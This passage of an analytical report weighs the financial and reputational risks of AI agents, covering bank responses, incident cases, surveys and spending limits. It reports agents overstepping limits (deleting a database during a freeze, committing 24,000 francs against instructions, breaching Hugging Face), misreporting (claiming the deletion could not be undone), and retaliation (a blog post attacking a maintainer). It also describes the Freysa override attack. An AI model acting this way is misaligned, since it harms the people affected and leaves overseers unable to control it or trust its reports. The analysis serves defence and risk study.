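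At the same meeting, the Committee judged that agents didn't yet threaten the financial system. It cited evidence about how firms use AI and how much more of it they intend to use. The finding is therefore reassuring about the number of agents in markets in early 2026, but it doesn't show how they would behave if there were many more.

By July, the Bank of England's most urgent concern about AI had shifted to cyberattacks and operational failures. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns of a significant increase in risk from both, because advanced models are getting better at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The report also warns that investors who have all bought shares in AI companies could deepen a fall in share prices, but this could happen without any use of agents. The simulations of trading agents that Breeden described to Parliament would test herding more directly,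 once the Bank has results to publish.

The best-known precedent for a fast automated loss comes from trading software that followed fixed rules. On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 Securities and Exchange Commission order against the firm, a technician had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that kept sending out orders without registering that the customer orders had already been filled. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Staff later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which made it worse.

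An agent that repeats a mistake could lose money as Knight Capital did, and Knight's 97 unread emails are a good reason to test whether alarms reach anyone. But the two cases differ in important ways. Knight's engineers could eventually find the faulty code and work out what it would do with any order, whereas nobody can work out how a language model will interpret every news story. Knight also lacked a control that would have stopped orders once they exceeded the firm's financial limits. Such a control would have prevented most of the loss, but it would not stop 10,000 agents from selling at once if each stayed within its own limits. Knight could shut down its own servers, but if the agents belong to 10,000 different people, only a developer or broker that serves many of them could stop the selling all at once.

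## How does an agent's conduct damage a reputation?

A company's reputation is what customers, lenders and suppliers expect of it. An agent damages that reputation only when people learn what it did, or think they know, and blame somebody, so the damage depends on who hears. A bad payment costs the same whether or not anyone hears about it. In Project Deal, the people with weaker agents never noticed their worse prices, so they lost money but Anthropic lost no goodwill. A false story about an agent can also drive customers away even though no payment went wrong.

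### Whose reputation suffers

An agent's misconduct most obviously puts its principal's reputation at risk, because the agent acts in the principal's name. In the vending simulations, Opus 5.5 lied about a rival's price. A supplier who catches an agent in such a lie can't tell whether the model, its instructions or an employee was at fault, and will probably trust the firm's human buyers less too.

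A bank or merchant may get the blame for a payment it only processed. The bank's name and phone number are on the card, while the customer may not know who built the agent. Members of the Consumer Bankers Association have already suffered reputational damage from scams in which customers approved the payments themselves. A bank can refuse a refund and lose goodwill, or bear the direct cost of a refund it doesn't owe.

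An agent's conduct at one firm can damage the reputation of the developer whose model it uses, even if the developer has never dealt with that firm. Thousands of firms may use the same model, and a news report about one firm's agent is likely to name the model. The other firms then have a reason to doubt their own agents, even if those have worked perfectly.

People with no ties to an agent's principal or developer are in the weakest position when the agent harms their reputation. If it attacks them in a blog post, they have no contract to rely on and no account to close in protest. Employers and clients may find the post years later, and other software may repeat it.

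### How lost trust becomes lost money

When customers leave because of an agent's mistake, the business loses the profit from their future purchases. Suppose a shop makes $30 in profit a year from each of its 100,000 customers, and 1% of them leave after a mistake becomes public. The shop loses $30,000 a year, or $120,000 in total if those customers would have stayed four more years.

Lost trust can also make funding more expensive. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, express this in a model of a firm's value:

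> value = (expected profit without an incident − p × L) / (r + λ)

Here p is the chance of an incident, L is its average cost, r is the return investors would require without the risk of an incident, and λ is the extra return they demand for bearing that risk. If a firm expects to earn $10 million a year after allowing for incidents and investors require 8%, it is worth $125 million. If a scandal makes them require 8.5%, the value falls to about $117.6 million, even if no customer leaves.

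Ceccarelli and Wang tested the model on US companies outside the technology sector after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which drew investors' attention to the risks of AI. They used ESG scores, which rate how companies handle environmental, social and governance risks. Over two weeks, shares in low-scoring companies did 4 percentage points worse than those in high-scoring ones. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts didn't differ between the two groups, but options that protect against a large fall became relatively more expensive for companies that managed social risks badly. This supports the idea that λ rose.

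Ceccarelli and Wang's later result is less convincing. Among companies heavily exposed to AI, a portfolio that bought low-scoring shares and bet against high-scoring ones gained about 55% in 2023 and 2024, or about 24% a year. They interpret this gain as compensation for risk. But in the simple formula, λ has to rise by only about a third of a percentage point to cause a 4% fall in value, so most of the gain probably had another cause. The study also measures investors' fear of incidents, since no company's agent had misbehaved.

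Investigations cost money even when they find no wrongdoing, because lawyers and staff have to respond to them. A fall in the share price reflects investors' estimate of all the future costs, including lost customers, more expensive funding and legal bills, so adding it to those costs counts the same damage twice.

### Air Canada's chatbot

In the best-known case of reputational damage from a company's chatbot, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled. The chatbot also linked to a page with the airline's policy, which ruled out applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline refused a refund. It said it had offered a C$200 coupon, which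 Moffatt did not accept.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision seems to contain two C$10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour. The damages should have been C$670.88 by the decision's own figures.

Business Law Today cites coverage of the Air Canada chatbot case in the Washington Post, among others. More than a year later, Goodin (2025), in *The hidden risks of AI agents*, still called it one of the most famous cases of its kind. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its representatives told customers, "including a chatbot", which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". This defence probably attracted more attention than the chatbot's mistake, because an airline disowning its own chatbot to avoid refunding a bereaved customer is more newsworthy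 than an error on a website.

The chatbot had no financial authority, and law firm McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it is unclear from the decision whether the chatbot used AI. The case shows that a small dispute can get a lot of publicity, but not that the airline lost bookings as a result. Many people choose flights by price and departure time, and may keep flying with an airline they dislike.

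### An agent attacks a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a charting library for the Python programming language. In February 2026, he rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. The project required a person to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set the task aside for beginners. Willison (2026) reported that the agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

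The agent's 1,100-word post persuaded some readers. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh writes that about a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side, usually when people had followed a link directly to its blog. This was his impression, not a systematic count, but it shows how an accusation can spread without its context. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed AI-fabricated quotations to him. The site withdrew the article, and its reporter apologised.

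Shambaugh was unusually well prepared because he already knew how such agents worked, and he spent hours that day writing a reply. In the third post of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he concluded that this had contained the damage "for now". He described harm to his name and lost time, but no lost income, so the case provides no figure for financial loss.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. In a statement included in the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the operator said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before publication, and that they usually answered the agent's questions about comments with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent's instructions included "Don't stand down". Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed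 or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person had posed as an agent.

His main evidence is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours into that stretch. This makes it very likely that software ran the account, but doesn't rule out a short message from the operator telling the agent to retaliate. The operator's denial can't be verified.

The difference hardly matters to Shambaugh, because the damage to him is the same. The operator's anonymity matters more. Ars Technica had to apologise because readers knew whom to blame and it had a reputation to protect. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and lost no reputation under their own name. Fear of bad publicity therefore gives a well-known company a reason to supervise its agents, but it puts little pressure on an anonymous operator.

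### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nearly 700 agents coordinated the attack, according to a report covered in AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026).

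OpenAI didn't obviously lose customers. On 13 August, The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) put its revenue at more than $40 billion a year. By 29 September it was close to $70 billion, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026). The company didn't seem to be losing investors either. Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) described a target far above March's valuation of $852 billion, though OpenAI may not achieve it.

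An increase of up to 75% in less than seven weeks is so large that the two revenue figures may not measure the same thing. Both figures date from after the break-in, and OpenAI began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, between them. The figures make it unlikely that customers left in large numbers, but revenue might have grown faster without the break-in.

Two factors may also limit how many customers a developer loses after a break-in. OpenAI's customers weren't the victims, and those who wanted a developer with a cleaner record had fewer alternatives. Anthropic had disclosed similar breaches in late July, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A bank may lose more customers if they can easily switch to a competitor.

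### Share prices after AI incidents

For companies with listed shares, researchers can estimate the damage with an event study, which compares a share's return after an incident with the return it would normally have had. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard formula:

> abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The researcher estimates α and β from about a year of daily returns before the event. If α is zero and β is 1.2, a share that falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1% has an abnormal return of −4% + 1.2% = −2.8%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

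*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that they reduced the companies' value. Small firms lost more than large ones, and recent failures had a stronger effect than older ones. Inaccurate results hurt share prices most, followed by problems with safety, privacy and fairness. The same order is plausible for agents that handle money, because a customer notices a wrong payment sooner than an unfair one.

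*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (Durongkadej, Hu and Wang, 2024) reports that five US financial firms had an average cumulative abnormal return of −21.04% after AI incidents, while the wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. Event studies of cyberattacks usually find average falls closer to 1%.

With only five firms, one collapse can determine the average. A loss of about 85% at one firm and 5% at each of the other four would produce that result. Firms with incidents also had weaker cash flows and a higher risk of bankruptcy than firms without them. Durongkadej and colleagues present this as part of the incidents' impact, but firms already in trouble may be more likely to have incidents, or to lose investors for other reasons in the same week.

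A larger sample also makes small effects easier to detect. If a share's daily abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2%, the average across five unrelated events has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for 120 events. A study of five events could therefore miss an average one-day fall of 1%, while a study of 120 would almost certainly detect it.

Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) identifies a weakness in event studies that more data can't fix. News about one AI company can move the whole industry, including the index used for comparison. If a share falls 5% after an incident and fear of similar incidents pulls the index down 3%, the estimated loss is only 2% (with β at 1 and α at zero). The objection is sound, though Brattle's economists work on securities lawsuits and so have a commercial interest in the question.

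### Company filings and surveys

US-listed companies must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as such a risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. This count covers all AI risks, not only reputational damage, and the warnings may reflect legal caution more than actual losses. US regulators' 2011 guidance led companies to warn of cyberattacks whatever their exposure, and those warnings then became less closely linked to later breaches.

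Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with what the companies involved had told investors before and after. In half the cases, the company never mentioned that type of risk. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and only 1% led to a revised warning that referred to the incident. Companies would probably report more incidents to shareholders if they often caused serious reputational damage, so the low reporting rate is weak evidence that most did too little damage to matter to investors. Companies may also hope that nobody notices. Claude models did most of the classification, but a human coder largely agreed with them on samples of 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings.

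Surveys of executives are weaker evidence because they measure what executives worry about, not how many customers their companies have lost. Goodin cites one covering 58 industries, in which executives ranked AI misuse as the top reputational risk for companies in 2025. Surveys of customers would come closer to measuring those losses, but people who say they will leave a company often stay.

### Is reputational damage larger than the direct loss?

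*RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the common claim that AI failures damage a company's reputation more than its finances. It reviews more than 700 reported incidents and presents a dataset built from 68 harmful conversations with chatbots and similar systems. Reputational damage was the main harm to the company in almost 90% of incidents, and financial loss in only two.

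But Le Jeune and colleagues counted incidents without weighing them by dollars lost. One of their two financial cases is a factual error in a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot, after which Google's parent company lost $100 billion in market value. That loss may well exceed those from all the reputational cases combined. The case could also count as reputational damage, since investors lost confidence in Google and the company didn't pay anyone $100 billion. Reclassifying it would reverse any dollar comparison between financial and reputational damage.

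The sample also favours reputational damage because it consists of publicly reported incidents, and a company that quietly refunds a customer doesn't make the news. The researchers, who work at the AI testing company Giskard, acknowledge that this probably influenced the result. In 69% of the incidents, the company made no operational changes, which suggests that much of the damage was mild.

*RealHarm* also covers only text conversations, so it leaves out agents that make payments. Another incident review, *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026), concludes that most consequences for companies are financial. It counts reduced market share as a financial loss, while other analysts might call it reputational damage, so the two reviews may disagree partly because they define these categories differently.

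Reputational damage can plausibly exceed the direct loss when the direct loss is small. If Air Canada made a hypothetical C$100 in profit from a typical customer, losing nine customers would cost it more than the C$812.02 it had to pay Moffatt. The hypothetical firm that lost $216,000 through its payment agent would have to lose 144 customers, each worth $500 a year for three years, before the reputational damage matched the direct loss, and its customers may never hear about the theft.

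Many assessments of reputational damage give no figure. Kroll, a consultancy that sells AI risk services, warns that an unsupervised agent can erode customer trust and brand value "overnight", but doesn't estimate how much or how often. Kroll and Goodin, who runs an AI ethics consultancy, both benefit when companies worry about such damage. A more innocent explanation for the missing figures is that companies with the relevant data rarely publish it, and outsiders can't easily tell why a customer left.

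To get better evidence, researchers would start from companies' internal records of agent errors, so that famous cases don't dominate the sample. For each error, they would need the direct loss after recoveries and the rate at which affected customers left over the next year or two, compared with similar customers who weren't affected. To capture the effect of publicity, they would also have to compare the company with similar companies that had no incident and record changes in borrowing costs. They would need to record legal bills and refunds separately to avoid counting them as lost trust.

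Bank supervisors already have part of the data needed to compare reputational damage with direct losses. *AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) used confidential records from large US banking groups and found that those with more AI-skilled staff had higher operational losses per dollar of assets. The extra losses came from outside fraud, problems with clients and system failures. The study doesn't isolate losses caused by agents, and international banking rules exclude reputational damage from the definition of operational risk. But a supervisor could ask the same banks how many customers closed their accounts after each loss, and compare the profit the bank would have made from those customers with the money it lost directly.

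## What losses have been recorded so far?

Bank supervisors keep their loss records confidential, so the public evidence is mainly press reports, posts by the people involved and surveys paid for by security companies. Three of the best-known cases involve a definite sum of money, but none is a clear example of an agent mistakenly losing the money of the person or company it was acting for.

### A game, a trading account and a conference

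In the 2024 game Freysa, an AI agent held about $50,000 in cryptocurrency and was instructed never to transfer it. Players paid a rising fee to try to talk it into breaking that rule. After 482 attempts, one player won the whole pool of 13.19 ether, worth about $47,000, according to PYMNTS's *Social Engineering Game Exposes AI’s Achilles’ Heel, Experts Say*.

In developer Jarrod Watts's reconstruction, the winning player claimed to open a new administrator session that overrode the earlier rules, redefined the transfer function as a way to receive money, and announced a $100 contribution. The agent called the function to accept the contribution and paid out everything it had. Seth Geftic of the security company Huntress told PYMNTS that the player had simply asked the agent to ignore its previous instructions, and that AI systems used in finance already have safeguards against this. Watts's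 version explains more because it shows why the model treated the payout as a deposit. Geftic's reassurance seems too strong, given how often attacks on newer models succeeded in Chen and colleagues' simulated brokerage accounts.

The organisers had offered the money as a prize, so the payout wasn't a theft. The game is still useful evidence that an instruction never to pay doesn't reliably prevent payment. Just one of 482 attempts succeeded, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt had an independent 1-in-482 chance, at least one of 482 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time.

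The 2025 aixbt case looks more like a theft. Aixbt, a crypto trading account whose team presents it as an AI agent, lost 55.5 ether, or about $100,000. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* gives two incompatible explanations. According to posts from the agent's account, it "got baited" into sending the money to a stranger. A person affiliated with the project replied that nobody had tricked the agent, and that an intruder had accessed a secure dashboard and queued two malicious replies, which led to the transfer.

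The agent's posts are poor evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible story about a loss without any record of what caused it. The posts also put the loss at only 30 ether, and dropped the bait story after the team contradicted it. The team is better placed to know what happened, but it has a reason to prefer its version, since a breached dashboard is easier to repair than an agent that strangers can persuade to send them money. Protos cites no server logs or outside investigation that would settle the matter, and doubts that the account is an AI agent.

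Even if the team is right, the agent's authority to move money may have contributed to the loss. The intruder apparently didn't need the wallet's private key, because queueing two replies was enough to transfer the money. A limit on each transfer might have reduced the loss whether the intruder manipulated the model or only the dashboard.

The third case, which involved no payment tool, began one evening in January 2026. Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small startup in San Francisco, asked his agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it contacted people connected with the event and negotiated with a Swiss businessman. By morning it had agreed, against his original instructions, to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that he couldn't pay and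 that the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend.

The 24,000 francs were therefore a commitment, of which Heyneman paid about 15%. Some of that payment may not be a loss either, since it bought him entry to the event. The article doesn't quote his instructions to the agent or explain whether the agreement was legally binding, so it's hard to tell how far the agent departed from its task or how much he could have owed. The case still shows why the definition of financial authority has to include agreeing to terms, since a spending cap on his bank card wouldn't have stopped the agent from promising money in a conversation.

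### Coding agents that deleted data

An agent can also cause losses without spending money, for example by deleting data. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was testing a coding agent from the company Replit. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes.

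The main dispute soon became whether the data could be restored. Lemkin believed the agent's reply that it couldn't undo the deletion, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, said backups existed and promised Lemkin a refund, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Replit recovered the data, according to an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post.

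These reports don't estimate the incident's financial cost. The direct loss was probably the refund and some of Lemkin's time, which is far less than the phrase "deleted a company database" suggests. The agent's false answer could have done more damage than the deletion. Suppose restoring a backup takes an hour and typing in a record by hand takes five minutes. Someone who believed the agent and re-entered 1,200 records would spend 100 hours instead of one.

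Reports of later cases give even less detail. Blaze Media's *Banks warn customers* (2026) mentions that an agent from the coding company Cursor deleted a company's database in 2026 despite rules against destructive actions, but gives no cost. It also mentions that an agent deleted the entire inbox of a safety researcher at Meta, while The Star's earlier account reports that the agent had started deleting her messages "by the thousands", which may not have been all of them. Neither article gives a financial loss for this case.

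Incident databases mostly collect published reports, so they can miss incidents that firms don't disclose. If a firm restores a deleted database and tells nobody, there is no report to collect. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, groups reports by incident to avoid counting the same one several times. Its entry for the Replit case lists five reports, including The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

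### Agents in American bank accounts

On 22 October 2026, the news site Axios reported that large US banks were detecting outside AI agents in customers' accounts. It named Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo among the banks dealing with the problem.

In many cases, customers had chosen to give an agent their username and password, against the bank's rules. In others, Axios found evidence that "appeared to look like" agents taking actions the customer hadn't authorised, its reporter Madison Mills told CBS News. She gave the example of an agent that phoned a bank to complain without consulting the account holder. According to Mother Jones, a senior bank official also told Axios that banks struggle to tell an agent acting for a customer from one that has gone rogue. Banks were putting more resources into preparing for breaches and restoring customers' access afterwards.

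Reuters confirmed less than many later articles implied. Two people familiar with the situation told Reuters that major banks were blocking outside agents from operating in accounts and making transactions. IBTimes UK noted that only Axios had claimed that some agents went beyond their instructions. A person in the banking industry added that banks typically flag and block transactions by agents using a customer's login. Such transactions can't be called unauthorised if the customer shared the password, according to the Reuters text in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026).

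The word "unauthorised" could therefore mean that a bank had not approved the agent that logged in, which can be harmless to the customer, or that a customer had not approved what the agent did, a failure that could cost money.

Morgan Stanley reportedly blocks agents, but its spokesperson said that the bank had seen no unauthorised agent activity on its platforms. A bank can block agents as a precaution, so its appearance on Axios's list isn't evidence that an agent misbehaved there.

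David Sacks of the White House went further, arguing that most of the activity was customers sharing their credentials so that agents could act for them. He wrote that these were "in no way cyberattacks". Sacks is a technology investor and wants banks to support such agents, so he had reasons to play the problem down. But Mills herself told CBS News that the agents weren't hacking or emptying accounts and were largely following their users' instructions.

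The only available count comes from Charles Schwab. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, receives a daily report on blocked agents and said the number was "not many", because few people use agents that way. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports 10 to 20 attempts to move client money per week, which would be roughly 500 to 1,000 a year. Schwab stopped these attempts, so they cost customers nothing directly, but the figure excludes any agents it failed to recognise. The review warns that a bank's systems cannot distinguish an agent using a customer's password from the customer.

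No report established that a customer had lost money. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* stated this explicitly, and IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* described the reports as evidence of a risk, not of widespread unauthorised transfers. This is mildly reassuring, because if agents had emptied many accounts, some of the victims would probably have gone to the press. Smaller losses, such as a late fee after an agent moved money out of the wrong account, could easily have gone unreported.

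The banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. An agent could move a household's spare cash from a checking account that pays about 0.1% interest to an alternative that pays between 3.3% and 5%. On $10,000, the household would gain $320 to $490 a year, and the bank would lose a cheap source of funds for its loans. A projection in the National Law Review puts the potential cost to banks at $47 billion a year, though much of that would go to their customers. The banks' security concerns may still be valid, but their commercial interest is a reason to want data from them as well as warnings.

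Since then, the banks have published more warnings about possible losses than figures for actual ones. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reported that by late November, Citi, PNC and Citizens had changed their terms to hold customers responsible for what their agents do. Ally Bank warned customers by email that AI services could misunderstand instructions and cause significant losses, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

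The new terms could make losses harder to count, because a bank that treats everything an agent does as authorised by the customer may leave mistaken transfers out of its fraud figures. US regulators might get better data. They had already been asking banks how they limit, monitor and audit autonomous AI systems, according to a Reuters report cited in TVN24's *Banki mają nowy problem. AI loguje się na konta klientów*.

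### Surveys that security companies paid for

Surveys suggest that losses are much more common than the published cases indicate. The most widely quoted survey appears in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), where 65% of respondents reported "AI agent-related incidents" in the past 12 months. The Alliance is a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, and Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling a company's AI agents, commissioned the report.

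A Cloud Security Alliance (2026) press release on the survey results lists data exposure at 61%, operational disruption at 43% and financial losses at 35%. According to The Paypers, these percentages apply only to firms that had an incident. Since 65% of the 418 respondents had one, about 23% of all respondents (0.65 × 0.35), or roughly 95, reported a financial loss.

In an earlier survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, 53% of organisations said that agents had exceeded their intended permissions. That survey had a different sponsor, Zenity, which also sells security for AI agents. Zenity helped write the questionnaire, but the Alliance's analysts handled the data, according to Claw Times.

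| Sponsor | When people answered | Responses | Reported an agent incident in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | September and November 2025 | 445 | 47% |
| Token Security | January 2026 | 418 | 65% |

The 18-percentage-point difference between the surveys probably arose because they reached different people or used different questions about incidents. A real rise over a few months is a less likely explanation. Both surveys covered the past year, so most of the two periods overlap, and even an unusually high number of incidents in December could hardly account for the difference. Chance can't explain it either, as the standard error of the difference would be only about 3.3 points if the samples were random. If the surveys did differ in their respondents or questions, the true share of firms with an incident is much less certain than it would appear from either percentage.

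The meaning of "incident" also differs between summaries of the Token Security survey. The press release used the broad term "AI agent-related incidents". A week later, Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) called them security incidents and added that every organisation with one had reported a real business impact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* described the agents as the cause. Since every affected organisation reported an impact, the survey probably missed minor incidents or counted very small effects as damage.

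Respondents may not have known the answers, either. In the same survey, 68% claimed high visibility into their agents, while 82% of organisations had agents they hadn't known about. Someone who doesn't know which agents are running can hardly attribute losses to them accurately. Security staff may also be more willing to answer a survey about agent incidents if they have had one, which would raise the percentages.

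None of the published percentages comes with the amount lost. A firm that paid a consultant for two hours and a firm that lost $1 million would both count among the 35%. The surveys are reasonable evidence that many companies have had some trouble with agents, but an insurer couldn't use them to set a premium.

### Why these cases don't give a loss rate

The sums from Freysa, aixbt and Davos total about $152,000, but $47,000 of that was a prize and $4,600 paid for Heyneman to attend a conference. That leaves the $100,000 from aixbt, whose team denies that the agent was at fault. The small total could mean that agents rarely lose money, or that few of their losses become public.

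To tell these apart, an analyst needs the number of payments agents have made as well as the number that went wrong. Ten losses would be alarming among 1,000 payments but trivial among 100 million. No source described here gives the total number of payments. The number of people who use Meta's Muse is no substitute, because it includes people who have never let it buy anything.

A single firm can do better with its own records. If an agent has made n payments without a loss, the highest loss rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record is given by

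> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 payments without a loss, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 1%. After 3,000, that upper limit falls to about 0.1%. The calculation assumes that payments are independent and that the firm notices every loss, so it doesn't cover a new attack that works on every payment or a seller who overcharges by too little to be noticed.

Underreporting also distorts the public record. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies rarely report AI incidents themselves. A firm that loses money through an agent often has no duty to disclose the loss and may fear embarrassment. About 95 respondents told the Cloud Security Alliance about financial losses, far more than the number of companies named in press reports. Underreporting probably explains some of that gap, and some losses may have been too small for anyone to write about.

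The published cases aren't representative of all losses. A reporter has more reason to write about an agent that promises 24,000 francs overnight than about one that pays the same invoice twice, though duplicate payments may well be more common. Crypto losses are also easier for outsiders to find, because a public blockchain records every transfer, while banks keep customer disputes private.

Media coverage has confused the causes. TechRadar's opinion piece *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* acknowledges in its text that the reports establish no financial losses, and Mills had said that the agents weren't going rogue. Blaze Media later wrote that some agents seemed to have accessed accounts without permission, although Mills had described agents that took unapproved actions once inside. If aixbt's team is right that an intruder used somebody else's access, calling that case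 an agent failure is a similar mistake.

The remedy depends on the cause of the loss. If the intruder used a stolen password to reach aixbt's dashboard, stronger login security might have saved the $100,000, and a model that resists manipulation better would have made no difference. If a stranger talked the agent into paying, the reverse is true. Firms can't choose between these safeguards using a database that files both cases under "AI agent loses crypto".

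## Which limits on an agent's authority are recommended, and do they work?

A limit on what an agent can spend reduces the loss whether a thief steals a password or deceives the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes established, deterministic controls that firms deploying agents can draw on in their infrastructure. These controls are ordinary software that always gives the same answer to the same input, so a persuasive email has no effect on them. The Forum is an association of large AI developers, which benefit if their customers do part of the security work, but it also expects developers to keep working on defences against prompt injection.

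A good way to judge a limit is to assume that an attacker chooses every request the model makes. An instruction such as "never pay more than $200" then gives no protection, as the Freysa game showed. A limit holds only if software that the model can't change blocks the payment.

### Limits on the account

If an agent has read-only access to a bank account, the bank's server rejects any payment it requests, so it can't lose money directly, though it can leak data or give bad advice. The customer has to make every payment by hand. Read-only access fails if the agent can get into the account another way. For example, an agent that also reads the customer's email might open a password-reset message from the bank and gain full access.

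A separate account with a small balance limits the loss to what the account holds. But legitimate purchases fail when the balance runs low, which tempts people to switch on automatic top-ups. If a $300 account refills by $200 whenever it drops below $100, ten refills let a thief take up to $2,300. An overdraft also weakens the limit. A small balance doesn't limit what the agent can promise, which was the problem in the Davos case.

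Spending caps work best when a limit on each payment is combined with a daily or monthly limit. A per-payment limit alone allows many small payments, and a daily or monthly limit alone lets one payment use the whole amount. Mao and colleagues say caps are difficult to set because a loose cap permits large thefts and a tight one blocks legitimate work. For example, a household that usually spends $140 a week on groceries but $220 before a holiday must either set a cap that leaves $80 of slack in most weeks or have an order refused in the busiest one. Caps also don't prevent small overpayments, such as when a seller adds $3 to each order.

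Traders can cap the price as well as the amount. On a blockchain, an agent can set a trade to cancel if the price moves too far. With a limit of 0.5% on a $10,000 purchase, a sandwich attack costs the buyer at most about $50. But Mao and colleagues warn that a tight limit cancels too many trades when prices are volatile.

A list of approved payees restricts who can receive the money. If the agent can't edit the list, it would stop a forged invoice from diverting a supplier's payment to a thief. The imaginary firm's agent can edit suppliers' bank details, so the list would be useless there until someone removed that permission. The agent can still overpay an honest supplier on the list. An online marketplace may count as one payee although thousands of strangers sell through it, and an approved shop may sell gift cards, which a thief can resell. The list suits a firm that pays the same 40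 suppliers every month, but it would prevent a shopping agent from buying from a cheaper shop that isn't on it.

Short-lived credentials stop working after a set time, and revocable ones stop when the owner cancels them. An expired credential is useless to a thief, but an attacker who controls the agent can use a valid one immediately. Expiry also hinders long tasks, such as waiting several weeks for a price to fall.

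Keeping custody outside the model means that a separate program holds the wallet's key and the model can only send it signing requests. Mao and colleagues consider this separation essential against attacks that target the key itself, because it prevents an attacker from copying the key and later emptying the wallet from another computer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)* recommends hardware-backed keys, which are even harder to copy. But if the signing program approves every request, it will also approve an attacker's. Requiring several agents to sign doesn't necessarily help, because the same malicious text may manipulate all agents built on the same model. Each additional signature also takes time, which matters for fast trading but hardly for paying invoices once a week.

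The table compares these limits in an invented case. An account holds $8,000, the payment tool accepts up to 30 payments an hour, and an attacker controls the agent for one day.

| Limit | Most the attacker can make the agent pay |
|---|---|
| None | $8,000 |
| Key outside the model, with no rules for signing | $8,000 |
| $200 per payment | $8,000, in 40 payments |
| $200 per payment and a credential that expires after an hour | $6,000 |
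| List of three approved shops | $8,000, but only to those shops |
| $400 per day | $400 |
| Separate account with $300 and no top-ups | $300 |
| Read-only access | $0 |

The daily cap and the separate account inconvenience the customer far less than read-only access does, and they prevent at least 95% of the possible loss. A firm could add a list of approved payees to either, so that a thief would also need to control an approved supplier. Gong argues that limits like these make agents economically useful, because a principal can safely delegate more when the agent must stay within clear bounds.

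### How a signed mandate works

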